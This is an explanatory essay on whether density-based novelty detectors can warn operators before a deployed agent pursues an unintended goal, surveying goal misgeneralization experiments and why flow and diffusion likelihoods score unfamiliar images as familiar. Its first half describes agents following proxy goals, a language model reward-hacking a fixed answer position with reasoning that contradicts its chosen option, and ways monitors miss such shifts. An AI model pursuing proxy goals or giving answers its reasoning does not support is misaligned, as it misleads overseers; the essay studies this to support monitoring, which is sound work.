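# Can density-based novelty detection warn before a deployed agent pursues the wrong goal?

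## What would an early warning of a wrong goal have to detect?

Density-based novelty detection identifies inputs unlike a machine-learning system's training data. A density model learns from examples how probable different inputs are, and an operator can treat improbable inputs as a sign that the system is in unfamiliar conditions. An agent, meaning a system that takes actions to reach some goal, can remain skilful in such conditions and yet pursue a goal its designers never intended. In AI safety, novelty detection might serve the more demanding purpose of warning operators about this before it causes damage.

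The standard example comes from CoinRun, a platform game with computer-generated levels. The agent starts at the left, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin and nothing for anything else. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent on 100,000 levels by reinforcement learning, a method that adjusts behaviour towards whatever earns reward. In every training level, the coin was at the far right, next to a wall. The researchers then moved the coin to random reachable places. The agent still got past the obstacles and enemies, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the wall.

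The agent could have learned either "move right" or "move to the wall", since both fit its behaviour. To tell which, Langosco and colleagues built levels with an end wall that the agent could pass through. All 114 times it reached the wall, it went through and kept going right. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues at DeepMind, 2022) repeated the CoinRun experiment with an invisible coin. The agent earned almost the same reward as before, which suggests that it collected coins only when it happened to run into them.

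### Losing the goal and losing the skill

This behaviour is called goal misgeneralization. It starts with a distribution shift, a difference between the situations an agent trained on and those it meets in use. Langosco and colleagues define it as a case where, after the shift, the agent earns little reward because it still acts capably but appears to optimize something else. In CoinRun, the agent appears to optimize "move right", a proxy goal that coincides with the intended goal in training but differs from it after the shift.

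In a capability failure, the agent no longer acts competently towards any goal. Langosco and colleagues illustrate this with the same game in the slides for their conference talk, changing the contrast of the images the agent receives.

Shah and colleagues show both failures in one agent, which must visit coloured spheres in an order that changes each episode. In training, a partner that knows the order often leads the way, and the agent learns to follow. When the researchers flip the agent's view upside down, it gets stuck near the top of the map. When they replace the partner with an "anti-expert" that always takes a wrong order, the agent navigates as well as ever but follows the anti-expert to wrong spheres. It loses points for each mistake and receives its past reward as an input, so its input contains evidence of the error. Standing still or moving at random would usually have scored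 0 or 1. The agent scores far less by following the anti-expert, because it is skilled enough to keep reaching wrong spheres. This is the main reason to worry more about wrong goals than about lost skills.

Langosco and colleagues also turn the distinction into a calculation. They ask whether a recorded trajectory $\tau$ looks more like the work of something pursuing a goal or of something following a fixed table of reactions, which they call a device:

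$$p_{\rm agt}(\tau)=\sum_R p(\tau\mid R)\,\eta(R), \qquad p_{\rm dev}(\tau)=\sum_d p(\tau\mid d)\,\eta(d).$$

The left-hand sum averages over possible goals $R$, the right-hand sum averages over possible devices $d$, and $\eta$ is the prior weight of each. Goal misgeneralization is low reward together with $p_{\rm agt}(\tau) > p_{\rm dev}(\tau)$. In a simple grid world, the probability of being goal-directed was 0.9999 both for trajectories that headed for the goal's old location and for those that went to its true location, and 0.07 for those that mostly wandered at random. Monitoring for purposeful behaviour can therefore detect a loss of skill but not a wrong goal. Only the intended reward distinguishes the two purposeful cases, and there may be nobody to compute it in deployment.

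The definition also applies outside video games and reinforcement learning. Shah and colleagues require that the model could still manage the intended task in the new setting, perhaps after light tuning, while its behaviour fits some other goal. They do not require an inner representation of a goal, let alone a desire. In one of their cases, they gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten sample dialogues in which the task was to evaluate an expression with exactly two unknowns after getting their values from the user. Given 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, it responded "What's 6?", which fits the goal of putting at least one question to the user before answering.

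Another case from Shah and colleagues matters for early warning because the agent causes the shift itself. They trained an agent in a grid world where it earns reward for apples and can pick up shields for protection against monsters. Training episodes lasted 25 steps, and monsters are almost always around for that long, so shields are worth having. Episodes of 200 steps started with nothing unusual, but the agent often destroyed all the monsters and then kept gathering shields at the expense of apples.

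### Why the training reward cannot tell the two goals apart

The experiments always rewarded the intended goal, giving the agent 10 for reaching the coin and nothing for reaching the wall. But on every training level, the same run to the right achieves both goals, so an agent pursuing either one earns the same score.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, call a level non-distinguishing if every policy (rule for choosing actions) that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the intended one. Training on such levels gives no signal against the proxy. On a distinguishing level, some policy that is optimal for the proxy falls more than $C$ short of the best achievable intended reward.

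They prove that including a few distinguishing levels in training may not stop a policy from learning to pursue the proxy. Suppose total reward runs from 0 to 1 and a share $\alpha$ of training levels is distinguishing. A policy that pursues the proxy everywhere loses at most $\alpha$ on average, so a training process that accepts any policy within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum can select it whenever $\alpha \le \varepsilon$. If a share $\beta$ of deployment levels is distinguishing, the same policy can lose more than $\beta C$ on average in deployment. With $\alpha = 0.01$, $\beta = 0.9$ and $C = 0.5$, the policy loses at most 0.01 in training but can lose more than 0.45 in deployment.

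The theorem shows that this can happen, but real agents may be easier to correct. Langosco and colleagues found that randomly placing the coin in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. In the replication by Shah and colleagues, spreading the coins over the last fifth of the level was enough. But they note that designers have to guess in advance which kind of variety will matter.

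*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) states the problem in general form. A training environment is ambiguous between two goals if both have the same optimal policies under every training distribution. If the goals diverge badly elsewhere, and the training method does not favor any one of the agents that are fully capable in training, it may produce one that pursues the wrong goal after a shift. This outcome is not certain, because something other than the reward has to determine which goal the agent learns.

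*Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) uses a simplified model in which a language model is a weighted mixture of fixed policies and reinforcement learning changes only the weights. Policies that earn less than the best fade away. Among policies tied for best, the one that started with more weight extends its lead. If real training works similarly, a reward that fits "reach the coin" and "move right" equally well would amplify whichever leaning the network had at the start.

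The 2022 experiments first demonstrated the idea, mostly with small game-playing agents. Recent work has extended it to language models. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar, 2026) built what amounts to a text version of CoinRun. It turned school mathematics problems into multiple-choice questions, with the correct answer always at option A in training and the options shuffled in testing. A Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters trained this way chose A 99% of the time and got 26% of the test questions right, while the same model trained on shuffled options got 67% right.

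A 3-billion-parameter Qwen model often did the arithmetic correctly but still chose the wrong option. A second language model, acting as judge, found that on 66% of questions the written reasoning supported the correct answer while the chosen option was wrong. A stricter check of the final number in the reasoning found this on 19% of questions. Larger Qwen models mostly did not take the shortcut.

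Wrong goals can also follow a consistent pattern. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 maze agents to seek particular coloured shapes, then offered each agent pairs of objects in 276 test environments. In about 90% of held-out pairs, a single score per object correctly predicted which of the two an agent would reach more often. The training reward had not determined these preferences.

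In current language models, two goals can be hard to tell apart even on close inspection. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) gives the example of a model that comes to believe its grader rewards a certain style of code and starts writing in that style. The model may be trying to satisfy the grader, or it may have inferred that the user also likes the style.

### The parts of a novelty detector

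The proxy goal is present throughout training and does no harm there. The environment changes in deployment, and the earliest warning an operator could hope for is that the agent has entered a situation where the proxy goal and the intended goal lead to different actions. A novelty detector has no access to goals, so it can detect such situations only indirectly. It measures how unfamiliar an input is, and operators hope that the situations where the goals diverge are among the unfamiliar ones.

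*OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026), a test suite for detectors that monitor reinforcement-learning agents, describes how such detectors usually work. The detector first learns from in-distribution data, here recordings of the agent operating in normal conditions. In use, it scores every time step, and a higher score means stronger evidence that the step is out-of-distribution (OOD), meaning that it comes from a different source than the training data. A density-based detector gives higher scores to inputs with lower estimated density. The detector raises an alarm when a score passes a threshold. Most detectors in the suite set this threshold at a high percentile of the scores on normal data, so setting it requires no OOD examples.

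Three numbers describe how well this works. Recall is the share of OOD cases that the detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of in-distribution cases that it flags by mistake. Both depend on the threshold. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not. It is the chance that a random OOD case scores higher than a random in-distribution one, with half credit for ties, as in the formula in *Out-of-Distribution Detection on Graphs* (2025):

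$$\text{AUROC}=\Pr(S^{+}>S^{-})+\tfrac12\Pr(S^{+}=S^{-}).$$

Here $S^{+}$ is the score of the OOD case and $S^{-}$ that of the in-distribution case. Guessing gives 0.5.

Suppose a detector gives five frames from ordinary levels the scores 1, 2, 3, 4 and 7, and four successive frames from a level with a moved coin the scores 3, 5, 6 and 8. With a threshold of 4.5, it flags three of the four shifted frames, a recall of 75%, and one of the five ordinary frames, a false positive rate of 20%. Among the 20 possible pairs of a shifted frame and an ordinary one, the shifted frame scores higher in 15 and ties in one, so the AUROC is 15.5/20, or 0.775.

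Raising the threshold to 7.5 removes the false alarm, but recall drops to 25% and the only remaining alarm comes on the fourth frame. If the agent jumps over the coin on the third frame, the lower threshold gives one frame of lead time (the time between an alarm and the first action that serves the wrong goal) and the higher one gives none. The AUROC is 0.775 regardless of the threshold, and it would be the same if the four shifted frames had come in reverse order.

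Many detector studies lead with AUROC, so its failure to account for time is a serious limitation. Mittag and colleagues therefore separately record the delay between the start of a fault and the first alarm. One detector in their suite seemed to do well because its scores differed between early and late parts of an episode, whether or not anything had gone wrong. When its scores were compared with normal scores from the same time steps, its AUROC fell to 0.539. *What Information Matters?* (2026), a paper on novelty detection in graph data, cautions that AUROC can also make a detector look better than it is when OOD cases are rare, which is the situation to plan for with a deployed agent.

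### Four conditions for a useful warning

Shah and colleagues recommend monitoring deployed models for goal misgeneralization, ideally detecting it before it becomes catastrophic. A novelty detector can do this only if four conditions hold.

1. The shift has to show in what the detector receives. Mittag and colleagues tested this with a simulated moon lander. When they displaced and spread out the recorded observations, a density estimate picked out the change almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.997. When they replaced each observation with one from up to ten steps earlier, every single observation remained an ordinary one, and a detector that judges observations one at a time had nothing to find. The best of the eight detectors, which predicts each state from the previous state and action, reached only 0.697. Rare distinguishing levels in the training data raise a related difficulty. There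 may be too few of them to correct the agent, yet the density model has seen them and may no longer count them as new.

2. The score has to react to the part of the input that matters. A coin takes up few pixels, and a score for the whole image may hardly move when the coin does. The decisive difference can be smaller still. Barzdukas and colleagues prepared a language model so that further training on questions marked "Distribution: A" raised its accuracy on them from 40% to 63%, while accuracy on identical questions marked "Distribution: B" fell from 40% to zero, because the model refused to answer. One letter in the prompt separated the two cases.

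3. The alarm has to come before the harmful action. In CoinRun, running right is correct under both goals until the agent reaches the coin, so the useful interval lies between the coin's appearance and the jump over it. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, found that alarms based on the agent's uncertainty about its next action came mostly at the far wall, with the coin already behind it.

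4. False alarms have to be few enough that someone will act on the real ones. Mahato and Ren (2026), in *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, monitored a robot-control model in simulation and ranked the steps shortly before a failure above earlier steps with an AUROC of 0.972. The same monitor, with its threshold at the 95th percentile of scores from undisturbed runs, still raised 3.32 separate warnings per undisturbed episode. It was a classifier trained on examples of failure, with no density model involved, and the failures were losses of competence. A novelty detector gets no such examples to learn from. It also has a source of false alarms all its own, since an unusual observation can be harmless: a level with strange new scenery is unfamiliar even if the coin is exactly where it always was.

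## How does a density model score novelty, and why can unfamiliar data score as familiar?

Density has long been a candidate for scoring novelty. In *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation*, Bishop (1994) noted that engineers in industry found it hard to show that a trained neural network would stay reliable in routine use. Inputs very different from the training data were a likely source of errors, so Bishop described a way to measure novelty and demonstrated it on a network that monitored oil flow in pipelines.

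*Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018) describes the usual proposal, in which a system declines to make a prediction when the input's density is too low. The predictor was probably trained on few similar examples, so there is little reason to trust its prediction. A deployed agent could stop or call a person instead.

Integrating a density over a region gives the region's probability, and the density itself can be far above 1 where data are tightly packed. But it has to integrate to 1 over all possible inputs, so no model can raise it everywhere. Image models often assign high density to unfamiliar data, even though training raises the average log-likelihood of the training data and would seem to leave little density for anything else. This happens because of how the models compute a density.

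### From pixels to a log-likelihood

A normalizing flow is an invertible neural network $f$ that turns an input $x$ into a point $z=f(x)$ with the same number of coordinates. Training adjusts the network until the transformed data resemble noise from a standard normal distribution, whose density $p_Z$ has a simple formula. The density of the original input then follows from the change-of-variables rule:

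$$\log p(x)=\log p_Z(f(x))+\log\left|\det\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right|.$$

The volume term, the one with the determinant, corrects for stretching. It is the logarithm of the factor by which $f$ expands a small region around $x$. For example, if a sensor's readings are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5, the map $f(x)=2x$ turns them into standard normal noise, which has density 0.399 at 0. The map doubles lengths, so the readings are packed into half the width of the noise and their density at $x=0$ is twice as high, at 0.798.

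A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 coordinates, and a determinant of that size would be slow to compute for an arbitrary network. RealNVP and Glow, the flows in most of the experiments below, get around this with coupling layers. Each layer splits its input into a part that it copies and a part that it changes. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, write the layer as

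$$y_{\text{id}}=x_{\text{id}},\qquad y_{\text{change}}=\bigl(x_{\text{change}}+t(x_{\text{id}})\bigr)\odot\exp\bigl(s(x_{\text{id}})\bigr),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies coordinate by coordinate, and a neural network computes the shift $t$ and the scale $s$ from the copied part. Because the copied part is still there in the output, one can compute $t$ and $s$ again and undo the change. The log-determinant is simply the sum of the scales. A full flow stacks many such layers and varies which coordinates they copy.

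Suppose such a layer has learned to copy a pixel of value 0.8 as its prediction for the neighbouring pixel, so $t=-0.8$, and let the scale be $s=2$. If the neighbour is really 0.7, the output is $-0.1\times e^2$, or about $-0.74$. Its log-density under the standard normal is $-1.19$, and adding $s$ gives a total of 0.81 nats. If the neighbour is really 0.1, the output is $-5.17$ and the total drops to $-12.3$ nats. A large $s$ therefore raises the likelihood only if the shift predicts the pixel accurately, regardless of whether the pixels belong to a dog or a door number.

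Researchers usually report image likelihoods in bits per dimension, which is $-\log_2 p(x)/D$ for an image with $D$ coordinates and pixel values from 0 to 255. A lower score means a more likely image. A model that spread its density evenly over all 256 values would score 8. Because pixel values are whole numbers, a flow could assign unlimited density to those exact values, so training adds a little random noise to each pixel value.

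Other generative models calculate likelihood differently. An autoregressive model such as PixelCNN predicts each pixel from the ones before it and multiplies the predicted probabilities to get the exact likelihood. A variational autoencoder (VAE) treats each image as generated from hidden variables. Summing over all possible values of these variables would take too much computation, so the VAE computes a lower bound on the log-likelihood.

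A diffusion model learns to turn noise into data by removing the noise in small steps. *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists* (Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg, 2024) explains that a deterministic version of this process is a continuous normalizing flow, so adding up the volume changes along the path gives a likelihood. Diffusion models also provide a lower bound on the likelihood, as VAEs do. Either quantity can be used as a novelty score, just like a flow's exact log-likelihood.

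### House numbers that look more familiar than the training photographs

Until 2018, many researchers regarded density models as a safeguard against overconfident predictions. Nalisnick and colleagues put this to the test by training a Glow model on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and then scoring images from SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. They also trained one on Fashion-MNIST, which contains greyscale pictures of clothing, and scored the handwritten digits of MNIST. These are the average results in bits per dimension:

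| Images scored | Glow trained on CIFAR-10 | Glow trained on Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Training images | 3.386 | 2.902 |
| Test images from the same collection | 3.464 | 2.958 |
| Unfamiliar collection (SVHN or MNIST) | 2.389 | 1.833 |
| A single constant shade | 0.589 | 0.339 |
| Random pixels | 15.773 | 8.686 |

The model scores the house numbers as more familiar than the photographs it trained on. The difference between 3.464 and 2.389 bits per coordinate, over 3,072 coordinates, is about 3,300 bits, or 2,290 nats. The whole distribution of SVHN scores is shifted toward higher likelihood, so a few odd images do not explain the average. This is an example of likelihood inversion, in which a model gives unfamiliar data a higher likelihood than the kind of data it trained on.

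The detector correctly scores random pixels as extremely improbable, but it scores a blank image as the most familiar input in the table. If a robot's camera failed and sent a uniform grey frame, a detector like this might well rate the frame as more normal than anything the robot usually sees.

Nalisnick and colleagues found the same inversion in many other settings. A Glow trained on CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, also assigned higher likelihoods to house numbers than to faces. Another, trained on the much more varied photographs of ImageNet, assigned higher likelihoods to SVHN, CIFAR-10 and the related CIFAR-100 than to ImageNet. PixelCNNs and VAEs showed the inversion too. Averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained Glows made almost no difference. Stopping training early would not have helped either, because SVHN scored as more likely throughout training.

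The effect is not symmetric, however. A Glow model trained on house numbers (SVHN) gives CIFAR-10 photographs a lower likelihood, as it should. Kirichenko and colleagues found that when Glow was trained on CIFAR-10 and tested with SVHN as the unfamiliar data, its AUROC was 0.055, where guessing would give 0.5. When the datasets were swapped, the AUROC was 0.991.

Raising the alarm for high likelihood instead of low therefore does not fix the detector, because it would work for the CIFAR-10 model but fail for the SVHN one. For some pairs of datasets, likelihood barely separates familiar from unfamiliar images in either direction. The CIFAR-10 Glow, for example, had an AUROC of only 0.529 when the unfamiliar images were CelebA faces.

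Nalisnick and colleagues then looked for the cause in the flow's formula. The transformed SVHN images did score slightly lower under $p_Z$, as unfamiliar data should, but their higher volume term outweighed the difference. To test whether the volume term caused the high scores, they trained a version of Glow in which that term is the same for every image. The SVHN images still scored higher.

For this constant-volume version, they could analyse the difference mathematically. Let $p^*$ be the training distribution, $q$ the unfamiliar one and $x_0$ their mean, which the analysis assumes they share. Expanding the log-likelihood to second order around $x_0$ gives

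$$\mathbb{E}_q[\log p(x)]-\mathbb{E}_{p^*}[\log p(x)]\approx \tfrac12\,\mathrm{Tr}\bigl\{\nabla^2_{x_0}\log p(x_0)\,(\Sigma_q-\Sigma_{p^*})\bigr\}.$$

The matrices $\Sigma_q$ and $\Sigma_{p^*}$ hold the variances and covariances of the two collections, and $\nabla^2$ measures how the log-density curves. The log-density of a normal distribution curves downwards from its peak, so data closer to the mean score higher. SVHN and CIFAR-10 have roughly the same mean, but SVHN has less variance in all three colour channels. Summed over all positions, the channel variances are 49.6, 52.7 and 53.6 for SVHN and 61.9, 59.2 and 68.1 for CIFAR-10. In the constant-volume Glow, each channel's difference in variance is multiplied by a square, which cannot be negative, so the formula gives SVHN the higher score regardless of the values the network learns.

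The expansion is admittedly crude and holds only near the mean. But it also predicts that shrinking an image's variance should raise its likelihood. Moving pixel values towards mid-grey, which shrinks the variance, did make both CIFAR-10 and SVHN images more likely.

### Flows learn how neighbouring pixels relate

The variance argument doesn't cover what the network has learned, which Kirichenko and colleagues examined by plotting the shifts and scales that each coupling layer computes. In a RealNVP trained on images of clothing, the layers predicted the missing pixels of handwritten digits about as well as those of clothes, although the training data contained no digits. A pixel surrounded by black pixels is usually black in either kind of image. The scales, which add directly to the likelihood, were largest in plain backgrounds and big patches of one colour, both of which are common in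 images of house numbers and digits.

Kirichenko and colleagues then prevented the layers from relying on neighbouring pixels by making them predict the whole bottom half of an image from the top half, or the reverse. The first layer in the flow predicted its half poorly, but the next produced an almost perfect reconstruction, even for digits, which a network trained only on clothing should not be able to do. It could do this because the earlier layer had encoded information about the top half in the bottom half, where the later layer could use it. They call this co-adaptation, and like the use of neighbouring pixels, it works for almost any structured image.

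Forcing the prediction networks through a narrow bottleneck, which makes both tricks harder, led the Fashion-MNIST flow to give digits a lower likelihood than clothes. The same change narrowed the gap between CelebA and SVHN without quite closing it. A flow can also learn to separate two datasets if it is explicitly trained to give one of them low likelihood. A RealNVP trained to give CIFAR-10 high likelihood and CelebA low likelihood did so, but it still scored SVHN about as high as CIFAR-10. Such training is little help for early warning, since nobody can list in advance all the situations in which an agent's goal might go wrong.

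Maximum-likelihood training doesn't determine how a model scores unfamiliar data. Kirichenko and colleagues prove that, for any bounded density and any finite set of unfamiliar points, another density exists that agrees with it on all the training data and is as high as one likes on the unfamiliar points. Both densities have the same training likelihood, so which one the model learns depends on something else, mostly the architecture. Similarly, the CoinRun agent's reward didn't determine whether it learned to seek the coin or the wall.

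Schirrmeister, Ball and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Anomaly Detection with Deep Invertible Networks through Hierarchies of Distributions*, measured how much of the likelihood comes from such local detail. They built a simple score based only on how far each pixel differs from the average of its three-by-three neighbourhood. Its ranking of CIFAR-10 and SVHN images had a correlation above 0.83 with Glow's. Small Glow models limited to eight-by-eight-pixel patches matched the full model more closely, with correlations above 0.95.

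In another experiment, they split images into waves of different frequencies and combined the strengths of the waves in one image with the positions of the waves in another. To a person, the mixture looks like the image that supplied the positions. Glow's likelihood followed the image that supplied the strengths, with a correlation above 0.8, compared with less than 0.05 for the image that supplied the positions. Glow models trained separately on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN and a broad collection of 80 million small images also ranked images almost identically, with correlations above 0.96 for every pair of models. Because the score hardly depends on which data the model trained on, it is weak evidence of whether an input resembles those data.

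A density model that fits normal data better can be worse at detecting novelty, so choosing a detector by its fit can select the wrong one. In a Glow model trained on Fashion-MNIST clothing images, Schirrmeister and colleagues replaced the convolutional layers, which process local neighbourhoods, with fully connected ones. The new model fitted clothing worse, at 4.8 bits per dimension instead of 2.9, but its AUROC for detecting digits as novel rose from 0.15 to 0.81.

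Glow represents the objects in an image mostly in the coordinates it produces last, at its coarsest scale. When Schirrmeister and colleagues swapped those coordinates between two images, the objects swapped too. Likelihoods from this last scale had an average correlation of 0.26 between models trained on different data, compared with 0.99 for the full likelihoods. Using only the last scale's likelihood raised the AUROC for CIFAR-10 against SVHN from 0.088 to 0.929. The AUROC against CIFAR-100, whose photographs show different objects in a similar style, reached only 0.600.

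A related approach fits the density to features extracted by another network. Kirichenko and colleagues trained RealNVP on the outputs of an image classifier that had been trained on ImageNet. The AUROC for distinguishing CIFAR-10 from SVHN rose from 0.060 on pixels to 0.733 on these features. Flows trained on features of faces or house numbers separated the other datasets almost perfectly.

This can only work if the features preserve the differences between new inputs and familiar ones. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then tried to detect dogs by Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an input's features lie from the average features of each known class. The AUROC was 0.537, where 0.5 is chance. The network could learn to tell cats from trucks without learning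 any features that distinguish cats from dogs. An agent's features could have the same gap if its training never required it to tell a coin from a wall.

### Simple data have a head start

*Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem, 2021) gives a more general explanation that does not depend on pixels or coupling layers. It uses two standard quantities. The entropy $H(Q)$ of a distribution $Q$ with density $q$ is the average of $-\log q(x)$ over data from $Q$, and it is high when the data are varied and hard to predict. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $\mathrm{KL}(Q\|p)$ is the average of $\log q(x)-\log p(x)$ over the same data. It measures how badly the model $p$ describes $Q$ and is zero only if the two match.

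Adding the two quantities together gives the average of $-\log p(x)$ over $Q$. The average log-likelihood of unfamiliar data is therefore

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\log p]=-\mathrm{KL}(Q\|p)-H(Q).$$

The same holds for the training distribution $P$. Subtracting one from the other gives the margin by which the model prefers its own kind of data:

$$\mathbb{E}_P[\log p]-\mathbb{E}_Q[\log p]=\mathrm{KL}(Q\|p)-\mathrm{KL}(P\|p)+H(Q)-H(P).$$

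Novelty detection requires this margin to be positive. The term $\mathrm{KL}(Q\|p)$ measures novelty and grows as the unfamiliar data depart from what the model has learned. $\mathrm{KL}(P\|p)$ is the model's error on its own kind of data, which training is meant to reduce to zero. The entropies don't depend on the model, so training can't change them. If the training data are much more varied than the unfamiliar data, $H(Q)-H(P)$ is a large negative number and can make the margin negative even when the two kinds of data really do differ.

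This explains the asymmetry. CIFAR-10 photographs are more complex than SVHN's house numbers and presumably have higher entropy, so the entropy terms hurt a detector trained on CIFAR-10 and help one trained on SVHN. This also explains the blank images, which have hardly any variety.

The identity explains why low entropy raises the average log-likelihood of the house numbers, but a large enough $\mathrm{KL}(Q\|p)$ could still cancel that advantage. The pixel experiments explain why this term stays small for flows. A network that has learned how neighbouring pixels relate in one set of photographs also models other photographs fairly well. The bottleneck experiment probably worked by making the digits harder for the flow to model, since their entropy had not changed.

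### Inversion with a perfect model

One might suspect that a better model would solve the problem. An example with two normal distributions shows that it need not. Let $P$ be the standard normal distribution in 3,072 dimensions, as many as a CIFAR-10 image has, and let the model know it exactly. The unfamiliar data $Q$ have the same mean, but a standard deviation of 0.5 in every coordinate. The model's log-density is

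$$\log p(x)=-\tfrac{3072}{2}\log 2\pi-\tfrac12\|x\|^2,$$

so it depends only on the squared distance from the origin. Each coordinate adds 1 to that squared distance on average under $P$ and 0.25 under $Q$. Apart from the constant, the average log-likelihood is $-3072/2=-1536$ for the familiar data and $-768/2=-384$ for the unfamiliar data. The unfamiliar data score 1,152 nats higher.

The identity gives the same number. The model is exact, so $\mathrm{KL}(P\|p)=0$. The divergence $\mathrm{KL}(Q\|p)$ is about 977 nats, so someone who knew both distributions could almost certainly tell which one a single input came from. Halving the standard deviation lowers the entropy by $\log 2$ per coordinate, or about 2,129 nats in total, which leaves $977-2129=-1152$ nats.

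These are averages, but a detector has to judge individual inputs. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem show that the failure can carry over to individual inputs. If the average gap is $\mu$ and the variances of the familiar and unfamiliar log-likelihoods sum to $\sigma^2$, then by Chebyshev's inequality a random unfamiliar input scores higher than a random familiar one with probability at least $1-\sigma^2/\mu^2$. In the example, the variances are 1,536 and 96, so the probability is at least $1-1632/1152^2$, or about 99.9%. The detector's AUROC is therefore close to zero, even though its model has no error.

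The detector works very well when the roles are reversed. A model that matches $Q$ exactly scores data from $P$ 4,608 nats lower than data from $Q$, because the divergence and the entropy difference now both lower the score of data from $P$. The original inversion is also much milder with a single coordinate instead of 3,072, with an average gap of only 0.375 nats and an AUROC of about 0.30. The gap grows in proportion to the number of coordinates, while the random scatter grows only with the square root of that number, so a slight tendency toward inversion in each coordinate becomes a near certainty across a whole image.

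Agents that read a few sensor values instead of a camera image may therefore be easier to monitor. Kirichenko and colleagues trained RealNVP on two tables of particle-physics measurements, with 15 and 50 columns, using one class of event as familiar and the other as unfamiliar. The AUROC ranged from 0.71 to 0.88, and the familiar class scored higher on average every time. They note that the columns are also more meaningful than single pixels, so the number of dimensions may not fully explain the result. Inversion seems to be uncommon in tabular data generally, and *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?* (2026) examines why.

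### How much of the failure is entropy?

Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, tested the entropy explanation by adding random noise to SVHN images, which raises their entropy. They trained Glow on CIFAR-10 and on CelebA. With very little noise, the detector failed as usual. Once the noise's standard deviation passed about 0.01, the AUROC rose quickly towards 1.

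The experiment is good evidence that entropy matters. Noise also degrades an image's content, so the detector could have responded to that instead. Kim and Yoon answer that reducing an image to a constant colour destroys its content too, and earlier work found that such changes can make the inversion worse. Adding noise is not yet a usable detection method, because an operator does not know which inputs are unfamiliar and therefore need it.

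Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem themselves doubt that entropy is the full explanation. If photographs of animals and house numbers never overlap, a perfect model of the photographs would give house numbers a density of zero, and $\mathrm{KL}(Q\|p)$ would be infinite. The two-Gaussian example avoids this only because its distributions overlap everywhere. Real models don't give house numbers zero density, so imperfect fit is probably part of the cause. Nobody has settled how much each cause contributes, partly because entropy is hard to estimate for images. In the literature that *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) reviews, researchers still disagree, with some blaming estimation error and others the dominance of low-level features.

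More recent generative models still have this problem. Karczewski and colleagues searched for the images to which diffusion models give the highest density. They found blank images, cartoon-like drawings and blurry pictures, depending on how much noise the search started from, even though the training data contained no cartoons. Blurring an image raised its likelihood. On a collection of face photographs, likelihood had a 97% correlation with compressed file size, which they used as a measure of the information in an image. They were studying image generation and did not test a novelty detector, but the same tendency to give simple images high density makes Glow score house numbers as familiar. Li and colleagues examined flows and diffusion models as detectors and concluded that neither is well suited to the task.

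Most researchers have responded by adjusting the likelihood rather than giving it up. *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) lists attempts such as likelihood ratios, corrections for input complexity and typicality tests, and notes that nearly all of them still reduce an input to one or a few numbers derived from its overall likelihood.

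## Do typicality tests and complexity corrections repair the score?

Most repairs proposed since 2018 keep the trained density model and change how the detector uses its output. Each is based on a guess about why the plain score fails and helps mainly with data that fit that guess.

### Treating unusually high likelihood as a warning

The Glow model that assigns higher density to house numbers than to its own training photographs never generates anything that looks like a house number. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) explained this by the difference between density and probability. A region's probability depends on its volume as well as its density, and in high dimensions the region of highest density can be so small that samples almost never fall in it. The density of a standard normal distribution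 in $d$ dimensions is highest at the origin, but nearly all samples lie at a distance of about $\sqrt d$ from it.

Their test therefore compares the negative log-likelihood of new inputs with the model's own average, which is its entropy $\mathbb{H}$. It flags a batch of $M$ inputs if

$$\left|\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}-\log p(x_m)-\mathbb{H}\right|>\varepsilon.$$

Unusually high likelihoods now raise an alarm just as unusually low ones do. The entropy of a neural network has no simple formula, so the test uses the average negative log-likelihood of the training data as an estimate. The tolerance $\varepsilon$ is the 99th percentile of the left-hand side over 50 random batches of size $M$ drawn from held-out familiar data. An operator can compute both before deployment.

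The test does well on the two-Gaussian example, in which a perfect model gave the narrower, unfamiliar distribution a log-likelihood 1,152 nats higher than that of the familiar data. The familiar data's log-likelihoods have a standard deviation of only $\sqrt{1536}$, or about 39 nats, so an input from the narrower distribution is about 29 standard deviations above the usual value. The test can therefore flag it from a single observation.

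Real images separate less cleanly. These are the shares of unfamiliar batches that the test flagged, with false alarms on at most 2% of familiar batches:

| Glow trained on | Unfamiliar images | Batches of 2 | Batches of 10 | Batches of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 42% | 100% | 100% |
| Fashion-MNIST | MNIST | 14% | 100% | 100% |
| ImageNet | SVHN | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 2% | 20% | 74% |

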